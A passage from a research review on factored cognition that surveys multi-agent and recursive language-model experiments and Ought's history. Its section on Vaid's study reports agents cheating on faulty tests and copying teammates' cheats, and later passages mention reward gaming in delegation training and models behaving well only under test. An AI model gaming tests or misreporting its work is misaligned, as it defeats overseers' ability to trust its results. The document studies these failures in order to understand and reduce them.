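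Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the basic team across the five models, before and after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours.

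| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team in share of sepsis cases caught | Advantage left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

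The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. The safety document stated the system's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder. The lead made agents behave more like a single agent, while the document seems to have made them more cautious within their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and the benefit of the group chat was not statistically significant.

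The adjustment cannot prove that a lack of testing caused the missed cases, because something else about a run might have affected both. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. The results for the safety lead are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed who was responsible and the outcome improved. On the news task, though, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

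These results count against the idea that identical workers with a shared goal would avoid the faults of human organisations. They fit Wentworth's claim that coordination is hard even among people who want the same thing, since even copies had trouble coordinating. But both studies measured how agents traded off goals, and neither shows that a team is worse than an individual at solving a hard problem. The success of the safety lead and the document also supports Shah's point about protocols, because developers can write such instructions once and give them to every team.

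### Agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which each agent worked for a different person. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when one agent served all the researchers.

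Wei Dai's account would predict this, but the single agent had no rival users to favour and could see every request, so either difference could explain the result. Another of their settings suggests that information mattered. Four agents each had a fix to add to a shared program before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all four. The Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value and the single agent 92%. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the release manager's order of priority, the teams reached about 97%. Each agent still had its own user, but the shared ranking helped them agree on what to drop, much as prices do in Wentworth's account. The ranking also set whose wishes should come first, so it may have reduced the conflict as well.

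Teams of AI agents can also do excellent work. Paliskara and colleagues cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and say that many agents worked together to produce it. They also cite research that found a single agent often matches a team of identical ones.

### Cheating that spreads between copies

Copies have no rival interests, but they share weaknesses. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

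When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

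Some of the cheating had little to do with teamwork. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's code. But in another comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by an agent, while only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Models may be especially likely to adopt mistakes made by similar models, which would be a problem for a tree of copies. It would also make it less effective to give several workers the same question and take a majority vote, because that works only if they make different mistakes.

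Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A team of copies can therefore be very resistant or very vulnerable to cheating, depending on the model, whereas a mixed group is more likely to include an agent that objects. Objections can reduce cheating. In teams with one cheater and no accepted labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody spoke up, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

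### From free-form teams to a question tree

The agents in these studies had more freedom than workers in a strict question tree. They could open shared files or records, some could message each other, and many worked on a task for a long time. In a strict tree, questions go down, answers come back up, and each worker starts fresh.

That isolation should block some of the spread that Vaid observed, since workers on different branches never see each other's answers. Starting fresh also seems to help. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, which is close to the baseline. But workers still have to read the answers to their own subquestions, and some of Vaid's agents copied cheats that were clearly marked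 as rejected. So bad answers could still spread upwards, the direction Wentworth was worried about.

A tree also makes responsibility clearer, because whoever asks a question has to combine the answers and can't leave that to a colleague. However, the safety lead in the sepsis task could inspect and change the entire program, which no worker in a strict tree can do. The worker at the top would have to think of asking someone to test how the parts behave together, and then rely on a short answer.

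Lost constraints are likely to be a bigger problem in a tree than in a team. A coder who received an incomplete instruction could look through the shared folder, but a worker in a strict tree sees only the question. A tree could adopt the safety document as a fix, with the same short list of requirements attached to every question. But every worker would have to spend part of a short turn reading the list, and it would protect only the requirements someone had thought to write down.

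## Tests with trees of language models

Ought ran its experiments on people because the language models of 2019 could not yet reason about open-ended questions, and it planned to automate the participants' work gradually. On the third reading of the results, the human trials were therefore only a stand-in for the real test, a model-based tree in which language models split the tasks, do the subtasks, or both.

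Models change many of the conditions that limited the human experiments. All the relay chains totaled fewer than 300 turns, whereas one experiment in 2025 made more than three million model calls. Copies of a model don't vary in skill the way Ought's volunteers did, and a developer can write a protocol once and give it to every copy. A tree of models can also be large enough to devote whole branches to checking.

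If people are a poor substitute for models, as this reading implies, a success with people would not have shown much either. In 2019, supporters could also have used this reading to excuse any failure and wait for better models, but they no longer have to wait.

A good score from a tree of models is easy to misread, though. A person may have supplied the decomposition, the researchers may have picked a task that splits neatly, or the model might have done just as well alone. Interpreting the score requires checking for these possibilities and identifying which of the five claims (existence, discovery, cost, learning and honesty) the result bears on.

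### Early experiments

Ought's first attempts used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In one system, GPT-2 broke up questions from the Complex Web Questions dataset, such as what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. The system then looked up each part on Google and combined the results. Ought reported that it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. But Ought didn't report how well GPT-2 or a plain search did on the undivided questions, so we can't tell whether splitting them helped. The questions were also made by joining simpler ones together, so they are close to the easiest possible case for decomposition.

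In a second project, GPT-2 learned from human examples to split estimation questions into steps. For example, one can estimate the number of cells in a frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. On questions outside its training data, GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Some of the steps that didn't match may still have been valid, since dividing the frog's weight by a cell's weight would also work.

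These projects tested the learning claim, which experiments on people could barely address. GPT-2 needed highly structured examples, and Ought found that each halving of its error required multiplying the amount of data by a constant factor. If that factor were ten, cutting the error to a quarter would take 100 times as many examples. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that training language models to decompose might be promising.

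In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, used the larger GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written ones. The researchers fixed the splitting scheme in advance, so this was another test of whether a model could learn to do the subtasks, on a task where cutting the text into sections is an obvious way to start.

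EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it. In one test, GPT-3 worked out nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, in one go or step by step, starting with the innermost parentheses. The other test used functions that combined simpler functions. EleutherAI used one prompt to have GPT-3 identify the values it needed and another to have it combine them. The table shows how often GPT-3 got the right answer.

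| Levels of nesting | Expressions, step by step | Expressions, in one go | Functions, split | Functions, in one go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting produced a large relative improvement, but accuracy still collapsed as the problems grew. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because GPT-3 did slightly worse when EleutherAI padded the one-go prompts with blank spaces to match the amount of text processed in the step-by-step version. The function test may understate what GPT-3 could do, because EleutherAI's published example prompt contains mistakes. For instance, it gives f(5) as 5, when the function as defined makes it 44.

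EleutherAI also tried word problems with five possible answers. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% whether or not it saw worked solutions, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions left out the conceptual steps between the story and the calculation. So the gain disappeared on the one task where nobody had spelled out how to split the problem.

By 2023, Ought itself had returned to the subject, with models doing the subtasks. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, built decompositions by hand for questions about scientific papers, as part of Ought's work on its research assistant Elicit. They started with a simple version, looked for the step that failed, split or improved that step, and repeated the process. On papers they had set aside for testing, accuracy rose

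- from 71% to 98% at deciding whether a medical trial used a placebo;
- from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo;
- from 53% to 70% at reporting how well participants stuck to their treatment;
- from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing research.

The starting point already split the task into two steps, finding the most relevant paragraph and answering from it. Reppert and colleagues also tried an undivided version that put the paper straight into one prompt. It scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on describing it. The full decomposition clearly beat that as well, although the description test covered only 20 trials.

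Some of the details are less favorable to decomposition. On the first task, a simple rule that searched for words like "placebo" got 45 of 48 trials right (94%), compared with 47 for the full decomposition, though the rule scored only 10% on descriptions. The developers had also designed one branch to mirror their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any of them received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers. When the developers added a step to filter out irrelevant paragraphs, accuracy on the treatment question fell from 61% to 54%.

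The study therefore supports the existence claim for some real tasks, but not the discovery claim, because skilled developers found the decompositions while looking at whole papers and the correct answers.

### A million steps without an error

One of the main worries about large trees was that even a small error rate per step would spoil most long answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that this problem is sometimes solvable.

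The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier research had found that leading models working alone were reliable up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed completely beyond that.

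Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a model for every move:

1. The model receives a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The system throws away any reply that is very long or in the wrong format, because both tend to accompany confused reasoning.
3. It collects more replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
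4. The winning position goes to the next call, without any of the earlier history.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Then the chance that the vote picks the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

and the chance of finishing the puzzle is this number multiplied by itself once for every move. If p is 99%, a single reply per move has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. With a margin of three votes the chance is about 34%, and with four it is about 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method can cope with such a long task.

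This depends on the steps being tiny. If each call had to make 1,000 moves with the same 99% accuracy per move, hardly any replies would be correct, and two correct replies would have to agree on all 1,000 moves. Under the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly with a margin of three votes. Most moves needed few extra votes, but one took 18 rounds. Voting works only if copies of the model make different mistakes, and here they mostly did. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. On other tasks, agents may go wrong in the same way, as Vaid's did when they copied each other's cheats.

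The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The position of the disks contains everything the next worker needs, whereas relay players inherited long documents and had to guess what mattered. Once the strategy is fixed, each step has only one correct move, so a program can count votes by matching identical replies. The moves are also about equally hard, and the researchers could check any of them.

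Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied both the strategy and the size of the steps themselves, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They acknowledged that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, so the tree has no practical advantage on this task. The experiment shows that small errors need not ruin a very large tree, which removes one objection to the learning claim. It doesn't test whether models can find a decomposition themselves. Meyerson and colleagues say the central open question is whether there are important problems for which such a decomposition is impossible or would take too many resources to find. They have begun letting models propose how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, and call the first results promising.

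### Models that choose their own splits

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model choose how to decompose a task. They store a long document as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model is given only basic facts about the document, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to look at parts of the document, and that code can call a model on any piece. A few lines of code can therefore start thousands of subtasks.

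The table compares four set-ups. In the first, a single call gets the whole document. In the second, the model can search the document with code but cannot call other models. The third adds one layer of helpers, and the fourth adds up to three. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Task | Single call | Code only | One layer | Up to three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Questions about a body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
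| GPT-5 | Research across 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | Labelling and counting lines | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | Comparing pairs of lines | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Questions about a body of code | 20 | 66 | 56 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Research across 1,000 documents | 0 | 46 | 45 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Labelling and counting lines | 36 | 44 | 48 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Comparing pairs of lines | 0.1 | 17 | 23 | 21 |

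Most of the large jump from the first column to the others is not evidence for factored cognition. The 1,000 documents were too long for either model to read in a single call, so a score of zero was inevitable. Code alone raises GPT-5's score on that task from zero to 88, and helpers add only three or four points. The code-only column is the better baseline for measuring the value of handing out subtasks.

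Against that baseline, helpers made the biggest difference when GPT-5 had to compare nearly every pair of lines in a document. The task splits very naturally into parts, and the researchers designed it to require a lot of reading. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, often did worse with more layers. It made frequent programming errors, and each added layer gave it more chances to make them.

The same researchers ran a more revealing test on hard reasoning problems with many connected subproblems. They compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did when it worked alone, when it chose how to split each problem, and when it was given hints about how to split each kind of problem.

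| Subject | Alone | Own splits | Splits with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse with its own splits than with no splits. With hints, it did better with splits than without them in every subject. This is some of the clearest evidence that there can be good decompositions that a model is able to carry out but often fails to find. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the model could run code only when problems were split. Running code probably helped a lot in logic and chess.

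In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab treat these problems as an example of a general pattern in which people underestimate models because they use them badly. Ought explained the relay in much the same way, with untrained workers in place of models. The effect of the hints supports Zhang and Khattab's explanation, but people who already understood the problems wrote the hints.

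### Training models to split

A model that is bad at splitting tasks might learn to do it well. Several research groups tried to teach models this skill in 2026, often with the kind of isolation that Ought imposed on people. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), for example, the model solves each subtask in a fresh context and passes back only the result. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the same arrangement.

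Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Every agent in the tree is a copy of the same model, and each one's reward is

its own success + λ × the share of its subtasks that succeeded

where λ sets how much delegation counts. If λ is 0.4, an agent that solves its task with three helpers, two of whom succeed, earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The second term can help a model that rarely delegates to learn how.

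When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the model for the number of successful subtasks instead of the share that succeeded, it learned to launch lots of easy, pointless ones. Eventually its success on the real task collapsed.

With the better reward, the trees beat single agents that had received comparable training. The clearest result came from a crafting game where players make items out of other items. Gandhi and colleagues trained only on medium-difficulty tasks. On hard ones, the trees succeeded 88% of the time and the single agents 20%, even though the whole task fit in a single agent's context window. On research questions that required searching the web, the trees got 20 out of 50 right and the single agents 12.

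The trees finished hard crafting tasks 2.5 times as fast as single agents because many helpers could work at once, although they took 2.8 times as many steps in total. But they were about 18 times slower on the web questions, where each search depends on the last.

The crafting game is another task that splits into subtasks almost by definition. Gandhi and colleagues note that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the original task, while many real tasks need helpers to do different things, such as searching, debugging and checking. A model that learns to split tasks like the crafting game may not learn much about splitting these more varied ones.

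Training also requires a way to mark the subtasks, which don't come with correct answers because the model makes them up as it goes. Gandhi and colleagues had another model judge them in two of their three tests. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained one model to split tasks, solve them and write the criteria for marking them, and found that the improvement came from learning to write good criteria. That is encouraging for capability but awkward for the honesty claim, because a model that marks its own work may miss the same things in both roles. In their experiments, a correct final answer could keep the marking in check, but open-ended questions lack that safeguard.

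Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) ran the most ambitious of these studies, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained a model only on short tasks and tested it on tasks of the same kind 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training documents had up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and the test documents had two to four million. When the model worked as a tree, its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. A model that did not divide the task often learned the short tasks better but improved less on the long ones.

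The reason is that the program at the top hardly has to change as the text gets longer. A program that cuts a text into pieces, labels each piece and counts the labels works for a page or a library, and each helper still gets a short, familiar piece. This is close to the bet's assumption that training on small pieces of work could produce a system that handles very large ones.

Finding the right program was harder. On eight more varied benchmarks, an older and weaker model averaged 15.3 as an untrained tree and 22.6 when it read everything directly. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 46.1 as a tree and 30.5 when reading directly. Training on the short tasks then raised the newer model's score by only 2.4 points, because most of what it had learned did not carry over.

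Zhang and colleagues needed help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to raise the average to 58.5. Claude studied sample tasks and earlier attempts, proposed a program for each kind of task, and built practice tasks that the same program would solve. The smaller model then learned from worked examples that followed those programs. For three of the benchmarks, ready-made correct answers replaced the helpers during practice, much like the oracles in Ought's experiments. A model found these decompositions, which is progress on discovery, but that model was stronger than the one being trained and could study the tasks in full. The comparison also lacks a model that had the same extra training but worked on undivided tasks, so it is unclear how much of the last 12 points came from better decomposition.

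In a final test, the trained model had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. It solved individual tasks 97.5% of the time but finished only 55% of the chains, compared with the 90% or so expected from its success rate on single tasks. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47%, but training it to do so raised it to 78%. A protocol that works in theory may therefore fail until the model has practised it, as Ought suspected was the case with its human participants.

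### What longer time horizons change

While researchers were working on trees, single models became able to work alone for much longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR had found that time horizons double every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. At that rate, a time horizon grows a hundredfold in a little over two years. In Ought's thought experiment, the first 100 assistants multiplied one person's working time by about the same factor.

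One of the original reasons for the bet was that Ought knew no concrete way to train a machine to deliberate except on records of people doing small tasks. Developers have since undermined that reason by finding another way, at least for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the final result of a long piece of work and reward the model if it is correct.

It also makes the cost claim harder to satisfy. A tree of short-term workers now competes with a model that can complete longer and longer tasks by itself, rather than one that can only answer short questions. In 2023, Reppert and colleagues already expected that, without much better tools for building decompositions, training on outcomes would "eventually crush" methods that supervise each step.

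Splitting is still useful in practice, especially when there is more material than a model can read reliably, and the cost can be reasonable. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 with one layer of helpers cost about three times as much as a single call for labelling lines and twice as much for comparing pairs. Commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex now let a model call helpers from within a program. But these tools have a lead agent that runs for a long time and can look at anything, so their success doesn't show that workers that each see only a fragment could do the job.

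The results meet the lower of the two standards of efficiency, the one that applies within a single round of IDA. None of these experiments trained a model to give the tree's answers directly and then repeated the process with the improved model, so they don't show whether the gains would build up over many rounds.

Models also remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rewarding a model for good work is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good. Ought wanted to make progress on these kinds of questions, and longer time horizons arguably make the problem more pressing, since a person may have to judge much longer pieces of work at once.

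Few experiments have tested whether splitting would help that person. Most of those above compare a final answer with a known correct one, which does not require anyone to follow the steps. The nearest evidence comes from the book summaries, where Wu and colleagues found that people could evaluate the model's work quickly without having read the books. But these quick evaluations can miss errors, because someone who compares a summary with the shorter summaries beneath it won't notice a plot twist that an earlier step left out.

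Reppert and colleagues found that visible steps helped them locate faults. Their system wrongly reported 51 times that a paper did not mention how well participants stuck to their treatment, and they could trace all of these errors to the step that chose which paragraph to read. But they already knew the right answers, and the decomposition was small. The trees that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2026 averaged from 27 to more than 1,000 helper calls per task, depending on the model and its training. People could not routinely read all of those calls, so models would have to do most of the checking too.

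A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant errors in long pieces of work, show some people the tree of steps and others an ordinary record of one model working alone, and give both groups the same amount of time and the same AI help. If the people shown the tree caught more errors, splitting the work would be useful for oversight even where a single model does the work better.

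## What the researchers did after 2020

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the approach, left OpenAI about a year later to work on theory. Doubts about factored cognition could explain either move, but so could money, new tools or personal interest.

Suppose Ought had a 90% chance of stopping if the hypothesis was false and a 70% chance if it was true. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance, and learned only that Ought had stopped, should then lower that to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but the real difference between the two chances of stopping is probably not large. The researchers' next steps and the reasons they gave are a little more informative.

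### From judging games to Elicit

Ought turned first to forecasting. It built Ergo, a programming library that combines statistical models with people's judgements, and an early version of Elicit that helped forecasters express their beliefs as probabilities and track them over time. Stuhlmüller later explained that, during this work, the staff found forecasters often lacked good research and reasoning, not better forecasting software. Elicit became a research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises their findings. By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried it.

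One of Ought's founders called Elicit the natural continuation of the human experiments, because language models could now do the participants' work. That is a good reason not to return to human participants, but it does not explain well why the experiments stopped in 2019. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 until mid-2020, and Ought's next project was about forecasting.

Lack of money does not explain it either. Ought received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and by July 2022 it had also received $5 million from the Future Fund and nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

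Ought had not given up on decomposition. The same founder described Elicit as a bet on it and set the demanding standard that, at every stage, a system built from understandable subtasks should keep up with one trained directly on the whole task. In 2022 Ought also released a programming library and a tutorial for factored cognition with language models, which Ought's *Updates* lists among its main announcements. Ought would have had little reason to release them if it had concluded the idea was hopeless, though an organisation founded on an idea may also keep looking for a version that works.

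But the new version was easier because reviewing scientific literature follows a fairly standard procedure. That meant Ought's staff did not need workers with little context to work out how to break the task down.

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and most of the staff moved to it. Ought (2023) said the change would let Elicit raise money and grow, while Ought itself would do very little for the next few years. Ought might resume its activities if Elicit made a profit for its investors. The three board members who decided on the sale, including Christiano, did not cite any research result as a reason in their statement.

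Elicit announced $9 million in funding and more than 200,000 users a month. These figures are not evidence for the hypothesis, because a researcher who wants a good literature summary has no particular reason to care whether the system splits the task. Stuhlmüller had acknowledged in 2022 that the most useful features might teach Ought nothing new about alignment, and that a larger model might be the best solution to some product problems. He also worried about using decomposition where it wasn't needed, and thought a for-profit company would find it harder to choose well between research and product.

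### Wei Dai's question

In January 2020 Owain Evans summarised the claim-tree study in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, the computer scientist who was sceptical of HCH, later left the only comment, which nobody answered there. The results did not seem very conclusive to Wei Dai, and Ought had talked about running more experiments. Wei Dai therefore asked whether this was Ought's final update, what had happened, and what it implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition.

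Ought was fairly open about bad results, and described its own method as brittle in the January 2020 study, so bad results may not be why it went quiet.

A better clue is that Ought proposed fixes for claim trees but published no tests of them. Testing would have been the obvious next step if Ought had thought the fixes were easy to implement and likely to work. The lack of published tests suggests that Ought saw better uses for its time, which is a much milder judgement than deciding that factored cognition fails.

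Ought came closest to a direct answer in August 2022, when its staff took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone asked why Ought was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Stuhlmüller described the earlier experiments as "pure alignment research" and said that choosing the right task to break up, such as reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts, had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, the staff could not easily tell whether a simpler task would have tested the mechanism better or the mechanism did not work. The findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task, so he doubted that they would hold for real systems.

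This supports the view that the experiments were weak evidence. Goldhaber had said something similar about the relay, so Stuhlmüller did not invent the explanation in 2022. But Stuhlmüller was also defending the decision to build a product, and his explanation applies equally to good results. If Ought could learn little about other tasks from a failure on film reviews, it could have learned little from a success either.

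Another questioner asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. A staff member wasn't sure anyone outside Elicit was, but noted that Wentworth had implied new researchers were interested in it. Wentworth had been complaining that newcomers with little experience of companies were taking up the idea without hearing about its failures, and that a popular introductory course covered it without mentioning Ought's experiment.

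Stuhlmüller named three people who were interested in factored cognition: Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. He also mentioned Selection-Inference, a method in which a language model alternates between picking out relevant facts and drawing a conclusion from them. Like factored cognition, it builds an answer from small steps that make sense on their own, though its inventors did not present it as factored cognition.

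The list has only three names, though the idea had attracted millions of dollars. Two of the three later worked on related problems. Bowman helped run the debate experiments with human judges, and Uesato led one of the first studies of process supervision.

After single-turn and two-turn debate failed to help judges in the studies, Stuhlmüller wondered how much of the failure was intrinsic to supervision by people with little context, and how much came from the particular ways the researchers had let people interact with the models.

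### Christiano's move to theory

Wentworth's account of Christiano is simpler. He recalled that foundational research had been Christiano's fallback from the start, and in 2022 he wrote approvingly that Christiano had "basically moved on" to it. On this reading, Christiano had a plan and followed it when the evidence came in.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to January 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), initially as its only member. In his announcement, he said he was optimistic about theoretical work and thought there was a good chance of large improvements within a few years. He did not mention Ought's experiments.

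Around the same time, Christiano gave a different reason for preferring theory in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for stopping a model from deliberately deceiving people depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wrote that it should be possible to avoid this kind of deception however those facts turn out. A researcher with that aim looks for a method's worst case on paper, and can reject the method without an experiment if he can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Someone could adopt this approach whether Ought's participants had done well or badly.

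In 2020 he had also published a theoretical objection to his own scheme, writing that he did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete and lasting solution to alignment. He was concerned about what he called inaccessible information, which is information a model has that nobody can get out of it by checking its answers.

In rough outline, the argument starts with a person asking which action would put them in the best long-term position. A good answer depends, for instance, on which technologies will turn out to be valuable or whether someone is manipulating the person. A model trained by trial and error may develop internal features that track these things because they help it predict or succeed. People cannot directly check whether the model reports those features honestly, and they cannot train it to report them on easy cases and trust that the honesty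 carries over. A tree of workers can only pass up what some worker can put into words. If no worker can reconstruct what the other model learned, the tree never produces that knowledge, and a model trained to imitate the tree never acquires it.

This objection is more specific than Wentworth's. Even if people divide problems well, they might still do worse than a system that has learned things no division of the problem would reveal. The objection mostly challenges the claims about existence and cost, because the safe system would be less capable than its rivals. Experiments with puzzles and film reviews could hardly have tested it.

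Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he had become more pessimistic, and Christiano said no. He was trying to identify the hard cases for iterated amplification, and he suspected that other alignment methods would struggle with them too. The reasons he gave for the move therefore do not depend on Ought's results. Those results may still have influenced him, and Wentworth's recollection is some evidence that they did. But Christiano stayed on Ought's board until at least 2023, so he does not seem to have cut ties with the organization.

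ARC's present work has little to do with trees of workers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes an attempt to analyse a model's internal computations to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, instead of waiting for it to misbehave in tests. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was low enough.

The account illustrates the idea with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, the scores total 40.

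- Ordinary sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so the estimate is 40 / 1,000 = 0.04.
- ARC's kind of estimate starts from an argument that the two cases should be about equally common, and it treats each number as telling us nothing about the others. The 1,000 checks then change only their own share of the average, so the estimate is 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

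The second estimate could be badly wrong if the starting argument is wrong. ARC hopes that any such failure has a structural explanation that someone can find and add to the estimate. The approach is attractive for a model that might behave well only when it is being tested, because nobody has to assume that it behaves similarly the rest of the time.

ARC's work still faces a version of Ought's honesty problem, although ARC divides the trained model rather than the task. The ARC researcher describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into "pieces that can't conspire against you", and warns that inspecting one artificial neuron at a time would fail because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. The researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the kind of structure it needs to find.

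Christiano later became a senior adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. In its announcement, he calls alignment "a difficult technical problem", which suggests he does not think anyone has solved it, by decomposition or otherwise.

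### Process supervision

Other researchers took up process supervision more widely than any other part of Ought's programme. It means training or checking a system on the steps of its reasoning instead of only on its final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued for it by contrasting two reasons to trust a system. DeepMind trained the game-playing program MuZero to win, and people trust it because it wins. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before it unfolded in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

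Ought wanted AI to help with questions such as the effects of a policy over several decades, where results come too late to train on. It also expected that a capable system trained on a measurable result would eventually game the measurement.

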